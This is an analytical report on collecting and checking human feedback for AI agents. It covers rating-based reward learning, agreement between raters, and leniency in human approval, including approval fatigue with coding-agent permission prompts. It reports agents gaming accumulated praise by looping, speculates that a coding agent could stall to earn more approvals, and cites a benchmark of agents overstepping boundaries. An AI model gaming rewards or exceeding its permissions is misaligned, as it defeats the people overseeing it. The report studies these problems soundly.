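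The filter may be less useful elsewhere, because Yu and colleagues developed and tested it on the same set of ratings, from one simple task. STEADY also relies on each person's ratings including both praise and criticism. If an agent has become good enough to earn only 8s, 9s and 10s, some of the 8s will be labeled negative, and the learner will treat good actions as mistakes. For the same reason, STEADY's labels can't be used to measure quality. Two robots could get the same mix of positive and negative labels even if everyone rated one between 7 and 10 and the other between 1 and 4.

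### Rating-based reinforcement learning: from ratings to classes

Another approach is to treat ratings as ordered classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", without assuming that the steps between them are equal. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) show a person short clips of a simulated robot and ask them to assign each clip to a class. They then train a reward model, a neural network that gives every action a number, to reproduce those ratings.

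The reward model adds up the rewards it predicts over each clip and rescales the totals so that the worst clip gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then sets the boundaries between classes so that each class holds the same share of clips as the person put in it. If the person called half the clips bad, 30% neutral and 20% good, the lowest half of the totals count as bad, the next 30% as neutral and the rest as good. A strict rater and a lenient one who agree on the order of the clips therefore get different boundaries but can share the same reward model.

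For a clip with total R, the probability of class i is proportional to

exp(−k × (R − lower boundary of i) × (R − upper boundary of i))

where k sets how sharply the classes separate. The training loss for a clip is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the class the person chose. Suppose the boundaries are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and k is 10. The model's totals then lead to these losses:

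| Model's total for the clip | Loss if rated bad | Loss if rated neutral | Loss if rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 6.74 |

Training adjusts the reward model to lower the total loss, and a standard learning algorithm then trains the robot on the model's rewards.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that this loss treats the classes as independent and ignores their order, so it also explores training the reward model to predict the rating as a number. The objection is true of the loss in general but not of its use here. The probabilities come from a single total and ordered boundaries, so for a clip with a total of 0.1, the loss is twice as large if the person called it good as if they called it neutral.

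With two classes, the formula gives the probability of "good" as 1/(1 + exp(−k(R − boundary))), which rises smoothly as the total passes the boundary. This is the threshold model of binary approval with random error added.

To find the best number of classes, White and colleagues had one expert from their team rate clips of a running robot called Cheetah, using between two and eight classes. The robot learned better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. They suggest that two classes convey too little information and that it is hard to give each of eight classes a clear meaning. That explanation is reasonable, but the result comes from one rater and three runs per setting. With simulated ratings, more classes helped one robot and hurt another.

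Technical settings can matter as much as the number of classes. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with simulated raters. With two classes, changing k alone moved the average score of a four-legged robot from 133 to 248. Changing a standard component of the neural network more than doubled Cheetah's score in one test. So when an experiment finds five classes better than two, the only reason may be that its other settings suited five. Rose and colleagues also attribute some of the poor results with many classes to an uneven spread of clips across the classes. Most ratings come early in training, when the robot moves almost at random, so some classes get very few clips.

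White and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people, each of whom spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes choosing the better of two. The robots learned about as well from ratings as from comparisons, or better, and people found rating less demanding. But the ratings had only two classes, so the study compared approvals with comparisons and did not test finer scales.

### Learning from the order of the ratings

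Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, remove the boundaries altogether. Their method, R4, first appeared in January 2026. At each step of training it takes one clip from every class, has the reward model rank them, and compares the ranks with the ratings:

loss = average of (model's rank − person's class)²

Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which gives the training procedure no direction for improvement. R4 therefore uses an approximation that changes smoothly.

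R4 therefore learns only from the order of the ratings, without assuming that the step from "bad" to "neutral" equals the step from "neutral" to "good". Even so, 100 ratings spread evenly over five classes put 4,000 pairs of clips in order. But these pairs are far from independent, and one mistaken rating can make dozens of them wrong.

Kharyal and colleagues argue that White's method moves the totals of all the clips in a class towards the midpoint between its boundaries, and so loses the differences between them. By White's formula, this applies only to classes in the middle. In the example above, the probability of "good" rises from 61% for a clip midway between the top two boundaries to 73% for a clip at the very top, so the method doesn't push the best clips' totals down.

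They also prove that if the ratings contain no errors, the reward models with the lowest loss are exactly those that score every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower one. With random errors, the method should still find the right order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. In a simulated test, it did about as well with 80% of the ratings moved to a neighbouring class as White's method did with 10% moved. The moves were equally likely to go up or down, which is the kind of error the method handles best. If a rater consistently preferred worse behaviour, the method would still learn the wrong order.

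Eight people then rated clips of two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for a target and a one-legged hopper. They chose their own number of classes and could extend the scale if a clip was worse or better than any they had seen. They used between 4 and 12 classes, and some classes held a single clip. Kharyal and colleagues trained both methods on 100 ratings from each person for each robot.

| Average final score | R4 | White's method |
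|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences are statistically significant, which is impressive with only eight participants, though seven of them worked in computing. The study supports a way of processing ratings, but it doesn't show that ratings are better to collect than approvals or comparisons, because nobody gave either.

The team released the raw ratings along with each clip's score from the simulator. They warn researchers not to compare ratings directly across people, since a 5 can be the top of one person's scale and the middle of another's. People often gave different ratings to clips with similar simulator scores. Kharyal and colleagues see this as evidence of preferences that the simulator's score misses. The differences could equally be noise, and researchers would need repeated ratings of the same clips, as in Yu's experiment, to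 tell which.

### Ratings against comparisons

A designer can also avoid personal scales by asking raters which of two pieces of work is better. The same person judges both at the same time, so a tendency to rate high or low affects both equally and cancels out.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments, each with 100 workers on Mechanical Turk. Some workers answered with numbers, and others saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the higher value. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons and counted how many were wrong. In the experiments on slogans and image searches, which had no correct answers, they counted how often people disagreed.

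| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating slogans | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
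| Relevance of image results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons were more accurate than those derived from scores in all seven tasks. People therefore probably don't compare two things by silently scoring each and checking which score is higher, because direct comparisons would then be no more accurate.

Comparisons may not save time over ratings when people are judging agents. In White's study, people gave 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, because each comparison meant watching two clips. They watched more clips when comparing, though, at about 17 a minute.

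A comparison also conveys less information than a score, so it can be more accurate without being more useful overall. Shah, Parekh and colleagues worked out how the error in the final estimates depends on the noise in each format. The error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as judgements accumulate, so the less noisy format gives better estimates if its advantage is large enough. Their bounds are too loose to show how large that is. The bounds guarantee better estimates from comparisons only when the noise in comparisons is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores, and from scores only when it is more than about 70 times the noise in scores. Their practical advice is to try both formats on a few items with known answers and measure the noise.

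Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) make a stronger theoretical case for comparisons in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*. They study an agent that learns from a fixed set of human judgements and takes only one action in each situation. They assume the raters have a bias that distorts the scale but keeps the order of the actions. In one example, an action worth r on a scale from 0 to 1 gets an average rating of r².

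Actions worth 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03, so with the same amount of noise it would take about 11 times as many ratings to tell which action is better. In the worst case, the agent needs 16 times as many ratings to halve its losses, instead of the usual 4 times. The same bias makes it easier to tell apart actions worth 0.9 and 1, whose ratings differ by 0.19, so the harm depends on which actions the agent has to choose between.

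Ji and colleagues also prove that some agents never learn the best action from such ratings, however many they get. This happens when the data cover only some of the actions well and large errors are more common than the algorithm allows for. A poor action that has been rated only a few times can then look excellent by luck. But in the proof, the number of actions is the square of the number of ratings, so an agent with 1,000 ratings would be choosing among a million actions, a situation few designers face.

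Under similar conditions, comparisons do lead to the best action, and four times as many are enough to halve the losses. This result assumes that comparisons are unbiased, so the chance of preferring one action to another depends on their true values, while ratings depend on distorted ones. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and also analyse a case in which the same distortion affects both formats. In that case, choosing between two actions takes fewer ratings than comparisons unless the ratings are extremely noisy. If the noise in the ratings has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, it takes more than 100 times as many comparisons as ratings.

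That second result also depends heavily on the model of comparisons that Ji and colleagues assumed. In their model, a person choosing between the worst and best possible actions picks the best only 73% of the time. Real people would surely do better when the difference is that obvious.

Ji and colleagues suggest that human comparisons are probably less biased than human ratings, because training on comparisons has worked so well. That success could have other causes, such as better algorithms or more data. Shah, Parekh and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In their experiments, people made fewer errors in comparisons than in ratings, but the results don't show whether the errors were random or biased.

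Comparisons are safer than numerical ratings against only some kinds of bias. They remove the effect of a rater's tendency to score everything high or low, and they do not depend on how far apart the rater spaces the scores. But they do not remove a bias towards one kind of behaviour. A person who overrates charming summaries will also tend to prefer the agent that writes them.

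## How agreement between raters is measured, and what it shows

The usual way to check approvals and ratings is to have a second person judge the same behaviour. If the two often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong, or they are answering different questions. But a designer can't tell whether 90% agreement is good without knowing how often the raters would have agreed by chance.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

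Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same label. It suits binary approvals and is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own approval rate but chose at random which cases to approve. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when their agreement equals chance agreement, and negative when it is lower.

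Suppose two raters judge 100 attempts and agree on 92 of them.

| | Each approves 50% | Each approves 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 46 | 91 |
| Both reject | 46 | 1 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% |
| Kappa | (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84 | (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.16 |

The raters who approve 95% of the attempts reject five each, but only one of those rejections is the same, so a designer who wanted a list of failures to fix would get two almost entirely different lists. The 92% agreement rate does not show this. Kappa alone would also mislead, because 0.16 sounds as if the raters hardly ever agree, when they agree on 92% of the attempts.

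In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, one AI judge reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on violations involving file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred. The paper attributes the negative values to the "prevalence paradox", in which a few disagreements about rare cases push kappa down despite high raw agreement. That is correct, but it makes the low values sound more harmless than they are. If a person flags one case in 100 and the judge flags a different one, they agree on 98% of cases and kappa is −0.01, yet the judge has missed the only violation and raised a false alarm. The 98% is no evidence that the judge is good at detecting violations, although one violation is too few to show that it is bad at it.

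Kappa is least trustworthy for comparing raters who have judged different agents. Suppose two raters each label 95% of good attempts and 95% of bad attempts correctly, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is 0.81 on an agent that succeeds half the time but 0.45 on one that succeeds 95% of the time, although they are equally accurate and agree on 90.5% of attempts in both cases. Their rejections are less informative for the second agent, however, because half of each rater's rejections are mistakes when only 5% of attempts fail. It is therefore best to publish the counts of joint approvals, joint rejections and disagreements, so that readers can calculate the measures they need.

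A low kappa sometimes reflects less agreement between raters even when researchers blame it on lopsided labels. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge with people who checked the work of iPhone agents. Kappa was 0.77 for whether the agent had completed the task and 0.69 for the individual criteria. Most of the difference comes from lower raw agreement, which was 89% for task completion and 86% for the criteria. The researchers attribute the lower kappa to agents meeting 67% of the criteria, which raises chance agreement. But chance agreement rose only from about 53% to 56%, which accounts for roughly 0.02 of the difference.

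### Measures for numbers and for larger groups

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who use unordered labels. For larger groups, researchers average it over all pairs of raters or use a related measure, Fleiss's kappa. For ordered grades, they can use weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two raters' grades are close.

Krippendorff's alpha handles all of these cases with one formula:

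alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

With binary approvals, two labels have a disagreement of 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Alpha is then close to kappa when the raters approve at similar rates, and in the two examples above it is also 0.84 and 0.16. With scalar ratings, the disagreement is usually the squared difference, so ratings of 7 and 8 count as 1, while ratings of 2 and 8 count as 36. Alpha also works when each rater has judged only some of the cases, as often happens when several people divide hundreds of long recordings among themselves.

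The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the usual choice for scalar ratings. It takes the three parts of a rating from the error model at the start of the report and asks how much of the variation comes from the first:

ICC = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of raters' offsets + variance of random error)

If these variances are 4, 2 and 4, the ICC is 4/10, or 0.4. Another version leaves out the offsets and gives 4/8, or 0.5. That version is appropriate only when every rater scores every agent and the designer just wants to rank the agents. An ordinary correlation also ignores the offsets. If one rater scores three attempts 4, 5 and 6, and another scores them 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is 1 although the raters never agree.

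The ICC also depends on how much the rated attempts differ in quality. If the variance in quality were 1 instead of 4, the same raters would have an ICC of only 0.14. A low ICC may therefore mean that the raters are poor or that the attempts differed little in quality.

### How averaging helps

A designer can calculate how much averaging will help from the reliability of a single rater. If that is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

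kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When r is 0.4, quality accounts for 40% of the variation in single ratings and error for 60%. Averaging ratings from five raters leaves the quality part at 40 and divides the error part by 5, which gives 12. The reliability of the average is therefore 40/52, or 0.77. Two raters would reach 0.57 and ten would reach 0.87, but it would take 14 to reach 0.9. The same formula applies to binary approvals if the score is the share of raters who approve.

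All this assumes that the raters' errors are independent, which they aren't if the raters talk before scoring, can see one another's scores or share a bias. The formula counts whatever the raters' scores have in common as quality, so it would still give five raters a reliability of 0.77 even if half of that came from shared error.

### Agreement in studies of agents in 2026

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 recordings of four phone agents attempting tasks in 59 apps. Nine graduate students judged whether the attempts had succeeded, with two to four students judging each recording independently. They could watch a video of the attempt and step through the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning. Pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of cases on average. An earlier study of web agents found 89.3% agreement.

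The phone study doesn't report a kappa, but 53% of the attempts have a final label of success, which implies a kappa of about 0.77. If the students' errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, each student was right about 94% of the time. The students discussed the cases they disagreed on before settling on a final label, so the final labels are probably better than any one student's. A second group would have to go through the same process to measure how reliable those labels are.

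Agreement was higher for some agents that operate a desktop computer. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate students in AI checked attempts at long tasks against a list of pass-or-fail items. For three of the agents, a second student independently labelled 30% of the attempts, and a third resolved any disagreements. The figures below concern whether the agent completed the whole task.

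| Agent | Agreement | Kappa | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 | 9.2% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 | 18.1% |

OpenCUA has the highest raw agreement but not the highest kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The agent fails almost every task, so two people would agree on about 90% of its attempts by chance, compared with 83% for Qwen.

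The students agreed less about EvoCUA's attempts, although they followed the same instructions. Perhaps it is easy to mark an attempt as failed when the agent gets stuck early, while a more capable agent produces more borderline work. If so, agreement will tend to fall as weak agents improve. The sample may also have been unusual, because the published statistics imply that the students passed about 36% of EvoCUA's sampled attempts, twice its success rate on the benchmark.

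The choice of cases can raise kappa as well as lower it. In *Hippo* (2026), two annotators reviewed 200 web tasks that an automatic check had marked as successes, and judged which successes were due to luck. They agreed on 195, or 97.5%, almost the same as for Qwen, but their kappa was 0.95. The researchers had chosen 100 cases that an AI judge had flagged as lucky and 100 that it hadn't, so chance agreement was only about 50%. A balanced sample is a good test of whether raters can tell lucky successes from others, but it doesn't show how well they would do on the agents' ordinary mix of work.

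Raters can also agree closely on safety. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LPS-BENCH*, asked two annotators to label 216 attempts by three agents as safe, unsafe or technically failed. The attempts covered nine kinds of risk, and each case came with its own written criteria. The annotators worked separately, did not see the AI judge's verdicts, and agreed on 210 of the 216. The paper doesn't report kappa, but in its other results about a third of these agents' attempts were safe, which would put kappa at roughly 0.94. The researchers left out the six disputed cases when they compared the AI judge with the annotators, so the judge's 96% agreement with people applies only to cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

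Judging individual steps takes far more work. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 67,000 labels on 305 computer tasks, and each task took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours. For each step, the annotator recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it and whether the step completed it. An experienced reviewer then gave feedback. At first the reviewers only read the annotator's work, but they found it hard to comment on all of it, so the team had them label the task themselves before seeing the annotator's labels. This also let the team measure agreement between annotators and reviewers.

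| Question about the step | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 0.987 |
| Did the step complete it? | 0.940 |
| Did the step make progress? | 0.869 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 |

These values are very high, but the annotators had at least six months' experience and had passed tests before they started. Long tasks also contain many easy labels, because two people who agree on where each subgoal began and ended will usually agree on which subgoal every step in between was for.

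*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores the quality of an agent's work at each turn, meaning one round of thinking, acting and seeing the result. Three professionals, from software engineering, data analysis and compliance auditing, scored 50 turns on whether the agent pursued the right goal, worked efficiently, used the information it had and checked its results. They followed a written description of each score level and first practised together on five other turns. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.874.

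That figure is hard to interpret. The paper also gives 0.874 as the agreement among the experts who wrote the first scoring guides, but the appendix it cites describes only the three people who scored turns. The paper does not say whether its kappa was weighted. Unweighted kappa treats scores of 0.8 and 0.6 as being as far apart as 0.8 and 0, so weighted kappa, alpha or the ICC would suit these scores better.

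| What people judged | Criteria | Raters | Agreement | What happened to disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a phone task | Overall success, judged from the task instruction | Graduate students | 88.4% | The students discussed them |
| Completion of a computer task | A list of items for each task | Graduate students in AI | 89.2% to 98.6% | A third student decided |
| Safety of an attempt | Written criteria for each case | Two annotators | 97.2% | The team left them out of the test of the AI judge |
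| Each step of a computer task | Four fixed questions | Trained annotators and reviewers | Kappa 0.85 to 0.99 | The annotator revised the labels after feedback |
| Quality of each turn | A description of each level of score | Three professionals | Kappa 0.87 | The team averaged the scores |

The phone study had the loosest criteria and the lowest raw agreement. But the studies also differ in their agents, tasks and raters, so the table can't show that the criteria caused the difference in agreement. Comparisons within a study are better evidence, because the same people judged the same recordings and only the question changed. In *OSWorld-Pro*, raters disagreed most on the two questions that leave the most room for interpretation.

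*LocalLSTC* (2026) found a wider gap, even with expert raters. Two PhD-level AI researchers looked for failures in 185 recordings of agents that operate software through its visual interface. For 87.6% of the recordings, they agreed on whether there was any failure (a kappa of 0.751). For particular types of failure, kappa ranged from 0.792 for getting stuck in a loop down to 0.472 for the catch-all category "other". Although the researchers used the same definitions and decision procedure, they gave identical sets of labels to only 63% of the recordings.

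*ATBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when three graduate students with a background in agent safety classified 50 unsafe attempts. Their answers matched the benchmark's final labels 80% to 88% of the time on what harm resulted, but only 60% to 72% of the time on how the agent had failed. These studies show that experts who agree that something went wrong may still disagree about what it was. They can't show how much expertise helps, because none of them had experts and novices judge the same cases.

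### Carelessness, unclear tasks and different values

Agreement statistics count disagreements the same way whatever their cause, but the right response depends on the cause. A rater may have missed a screenshot or pressed the wrong key. Two raters may have read the instructions differently. Or they may have seen the same behaviour and understood the question the same way, but want different things from an agent.

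Careless errors usually disappear on a second look. A designer can estimate how common they are by including some cases twice. Yu and colleagues did this and found that people repeated their own good-or-bad label only 76% of the time. Averaging ratings reduces this kind of error, and shorter sessions and better tools for replaying an attempt should also help.

An unclear task produces disagreements that cluster around particular criteria and persist when people repeat their judgements. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five annotators graded 30 outputs, and the number each marked "Below Target" on a criterion called Scope Adherence ranged from 1 to 13. The strictest and most lenient annotators therefore disagreed on at least 12 of the 30. The paper attributes the spread to different interpretations of the rubric.

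Averaging these grades would mix answers to different questions. The designer needs to rewrite the criterion, add examples of what passes and what fails, and have the raters practise together before they start.

Sometimes raters need better evidence rather than clearer wording. *OSWorld-Pro* points out that a subgoal can look impossible because the menu option it requires is hidden in an unopened submenu. Two careful people may guess differently about whether the option exists, and they need to open the submenu to find out, because no definition of "feasible" will settle it.

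Raters with different values can disagree even when they have the same facts and understand the question the same way. In one *LPS-BENCH* case, a user asks an agent to book theatre tickets for "the product leads" and to pay with "the card we used last time". Some users would want the agent to ask who the leads are and which card to use. Others would find these questions annoying and prefer the agent to look for the answers and make the booking. Neither group is mistaken, so adding raters would only measure the split more precisely.

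If half the users give the booking 10 and half give it 0, the average of 5 matches nobody's opinion. Discussion between raters can also hide the disagreement, because the more confident person may win and the final label will then look unanimous. A designer could report the split, let users choose how often the agent asks questions, or decide openly whose preference should count.

To find out which kind of disagreement they have, designers can return disputed cases to the same raters without showing them their earlier answers. If the raters give the same answers again, designers can ask each of them what rule they applied. Raters who misread the instructions will usually accept a correction, while raters with different values will understand the instructions and object to them.

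Raters can reasonably disagree about whether an agent made progress when its edit adds a feature but also introduces a bug. A rule could determine the label, but someone would still have to decide whether the feature matters more than the bug.

### High agreement from a narrow rubric

A designer can raise kappa by making a question clearer or by dropping the parts that raters disagree about, but dropping parts may remove what users care about most. Without Scope Adherence, the drug-discovery annotators would have agreed more often overall, but nobody would have checked whether the agent stayed within its scope.

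Raters often agree most easily on the least important criteria. When Jang and colleagues compared their AI judge with people, the two agreed on all 27 criteria about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but disagreed on 15% of the 166 criteria about what it had reported or answered. A rubric containing only criteria about taps would have produced near-perfect agreement without measuring what matters to someone who asks a phone agent about their spending, which is whether the total is right.

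Hu and colleagues told their annotators to assess each item on the list and "ignore all other implicit requirements", instructions originally written for an AI judge. This makes the labels more consistent. But suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to a client, and the list covers only whether the agent attached the report and sent it to the right address. Every rater would pass an agent that did both, even if it also attached the company's private notes on the client.

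Detailed scoring guides can have the same problem. For a task on reconciling sales records, the *ClawTrack* guide gives top marks for efficiency to an agent that reads all three files in one call or combines reading with other work. Raters can easily check that, but a finance manager would probably care more whether the final report was easy to follow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their four scores leave out the agent's style of communication.

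A designer can look for such gaps by asking some of the intended users whether they would accept the work, without showing them the rubric. If trained raters pass 90 of 100 attempts and users accept only 70 of those 90, the users' reasons for rejecting the other 20 may reveal what the rubric is missing, even if the trained raters agreed on every case.

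## Leniency and approval by habit

When trained raters all pass the same attempt, they may share a narrow rubric, or they may all be too generous. Leniency is a tendency to approve behaviour that falls short of the standard a rater is supposed to apply. A high approval rate doesn't prove leniency. Suppose an agent acts well 95 times in 100. One person checks every action and rejects the five bad ones, while another approves all 100. Both may believe, correctly, that the agent nearly always acts well, but only the second is lenient. Their approval rates differ by five points, and would differ by only one if the agent acted well 99% of the time, so leniency becomes harder to detect as agents improve.

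### More praise than criticism

People who train agents tend to praise more than they criticise. Knox and Stone cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 69.8% of reward signals were positive. In the first quarter of training, when the agent usually performed worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals.

Knox and Stone then went back to two of their earlier studies, in which 27 people had taught an agent Tetris and 19 had taught one to drive in Mountain Car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten rows a game, and many of those averaged less than one, yet their trainers gave more positive than negative reward.

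These counts are weaker evidence of leniency than they look. They include only the moments when people chose to respond, so a trainer who rewards good moves and ignores bad ones gives only positive signals without approving any mistakes. Some praise may also be meant as encouragement rather than approval. According to CogSci Summaries, a website that summarises research papers, positive and negative rewards evened out in one experiment when people could reward the robot itself as well as its surroundings. The interface may therefore explain part of the surplus of positive rewards.

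*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) treats the surplus of praise as a problem for robots that learn from people, because praise for poor performance makes the reward "noisy". The errors lean towards praise, so "biased" would be a more accurate word.

### When praise adds up

Giving every action the same bonus does no harm unless the agent sums the approval it expects over time. If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ of 0.99 per step, an average reward of 0.5 per step that never stops adds up to 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50.

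In Knox and Stone's maze, the shortest route to the water takes 19 moves. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each move towards the water and doesn't respond to moves away from it. A robot that steps forward and back forever earns an average of 0.5 per move, for a discounted total of about 50. A robot that walks straight to the water earns +1 nineteen times, for a discounted total of about 17, and then earns nothing more because the task ends.

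Knox and Stone call this a positive circuit. The trainer in the example neither praised nor punished bad moves. A −1 for each backward step would leave the loop with almost no net reward.

The table gives the value of each course of action for this trainer. In the last column, whenever the robot reaches the water, it returns to the start and carries on.

| γ | Stepping forward and back | Reaching the water, then stopping | Reaching the water, then starting again |
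|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 17 | 100 |
| 1 | no limit | 19 | no limit |

A designer can therefore avoid this loop by making the agent more short-sighted or by removing the end of the task, and Knox and Stone tried both.

### Short-sighted agents and tasks without an end

New agents learned from the recorded signals of the 19 Mountain Car trainers, with γ set to values from 0 to 1. With γ at 1, all 19 agents performed as badly as the test allowed, and with γ at 0.99, 18 of them did. The failing agents earned more of the trainers' predicted approval than the successful ones. For every trainer, an agent with γ at 1 collected more reward per attempt than one with γ at 0. But the trainers had taught short-sighted agents and might have responded differently to agents that went round in circles.

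The next experiment removed that objection by having 42 people train maze robots live, each with one of five values of γ. Success fell as γ rose. Robots that optimized only for the next signal (γ = 0) were significantly more likely to reach the water five times than those with γ at 0.9 or 1. Some trainers noticed that praise was not working and changed their approach. One, whose robot had γ at 0.9, reported that only the punishment key worked. Everyone whose robot had γ at 0 gave more reward than punishment, while most people with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward.

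Punishing more often did not reliably prevent the problem. Knox and Stone checked whether each trainer's signals added up to a positive total around any loop, and found at least one such loop for 35 of the 42 trainers, including half of those who had mostly punished. Any of those 35 robots would have circled forever with the discount factor γ set to 1.

A short-sighted robot doesn't circle, but its trainer has to teach it every move, because it learns which moves earn praise and not where they lead. Removing the end of the task avoids this extra teaching. Another 107 people trained robots that reached the water, went straight back to the start and kept collecting reward. Success was now about equally common at every γ below 1, and trainers who gave a larger share of praise no longer did worse. When a task never ends, a bonus on every step adds the same total to every course of action, so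 it can't make circling more attractive than reaching the water.

The far-sighted robots in this version also seem to have learned where the water was. Knox and Stone started each successfully trained robot from ten different squares that were not on its usual route. Of the 19 robots with γ at 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten squares. When the team blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another. Only one robot with γ at 0.9 and one with γ at 1 found another route, and none with a lower γ did.

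But this success depended on the maze being small. The robot recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone had it concentrate its calculations on squares it could soon reach, the median number of moves before it first found the water rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that praise was again the cause. Every square started with a value of zero, and praise raised the value of squares near the robot, so places it had never examined looked worse than familiar ones. With these limited calculations, removing the end of the task made no clear difference to success.

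Making every signal negative would also stop an agent from circling, since it would receive fewer negative signals by ending the task sooner. But it would then hurry towards any ending, including a bad one. In their last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the water was. As before, robots did best when the task never ended and they could recalculate every square. For practical use, Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning until someone solves the problem of large tasks.

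A coding agent could have the same incentive. If its reward were the number of steps a user approved, it would get more reward for 40 approved steps than for 10, even if 10 were enough to do the job. The agent could learn to work slowly even if every step users approved was harmless.

### What users of coding agents approve

Many coding agents ask the user's permission before taking a step that could do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these prompts and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic's figure was 97%.

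The rise doesn't show that people became more careless, because the agent, its users and the commands that trigger a prompt may all have changed. The 97% also leaves out actions that ran without a prompt. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

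Anthropic has also tested how often people stop a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, whom an Anthropic chart caption calls "paid developers", to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not cause anything dangerous to run.

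Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused, with a margin of sampling error of about two percentage points. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results in its announcement that an automated checker would replace manual approval as the default for most of its individual and team customers. Poor performance by human reviewers supported that decision, and the company chose both the commands and the testing conditions. In its earlier article, it had conceded that the checker is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

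The testers also risked less than ordinary users. A mistake could not destroy their own code, and they might reasonably have assumed that a test environment was safe. That would make real users look more lenient than they are, but knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful.

The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Someone who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start. Randomizing when the dangerous command appeared would help to separate fatigue from differences between testers, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it did this.

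Even if fatigue causes the entire fall, it explains only a small part of the problem. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, so a break could at best bring them back to that level.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 14% of those too, their refusals would not help distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones.

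### Two readings of 97%

The approval rate may be high because nearly everything the agent asks to do is harmless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible. This supports the explanation only weakly, because a language model classified the actions and they came from many companies' agents, not just Claude Code. They also included routine steps for which Claude Code would never ask permission, so the share of risky actions among those it does ask about is probably higher.

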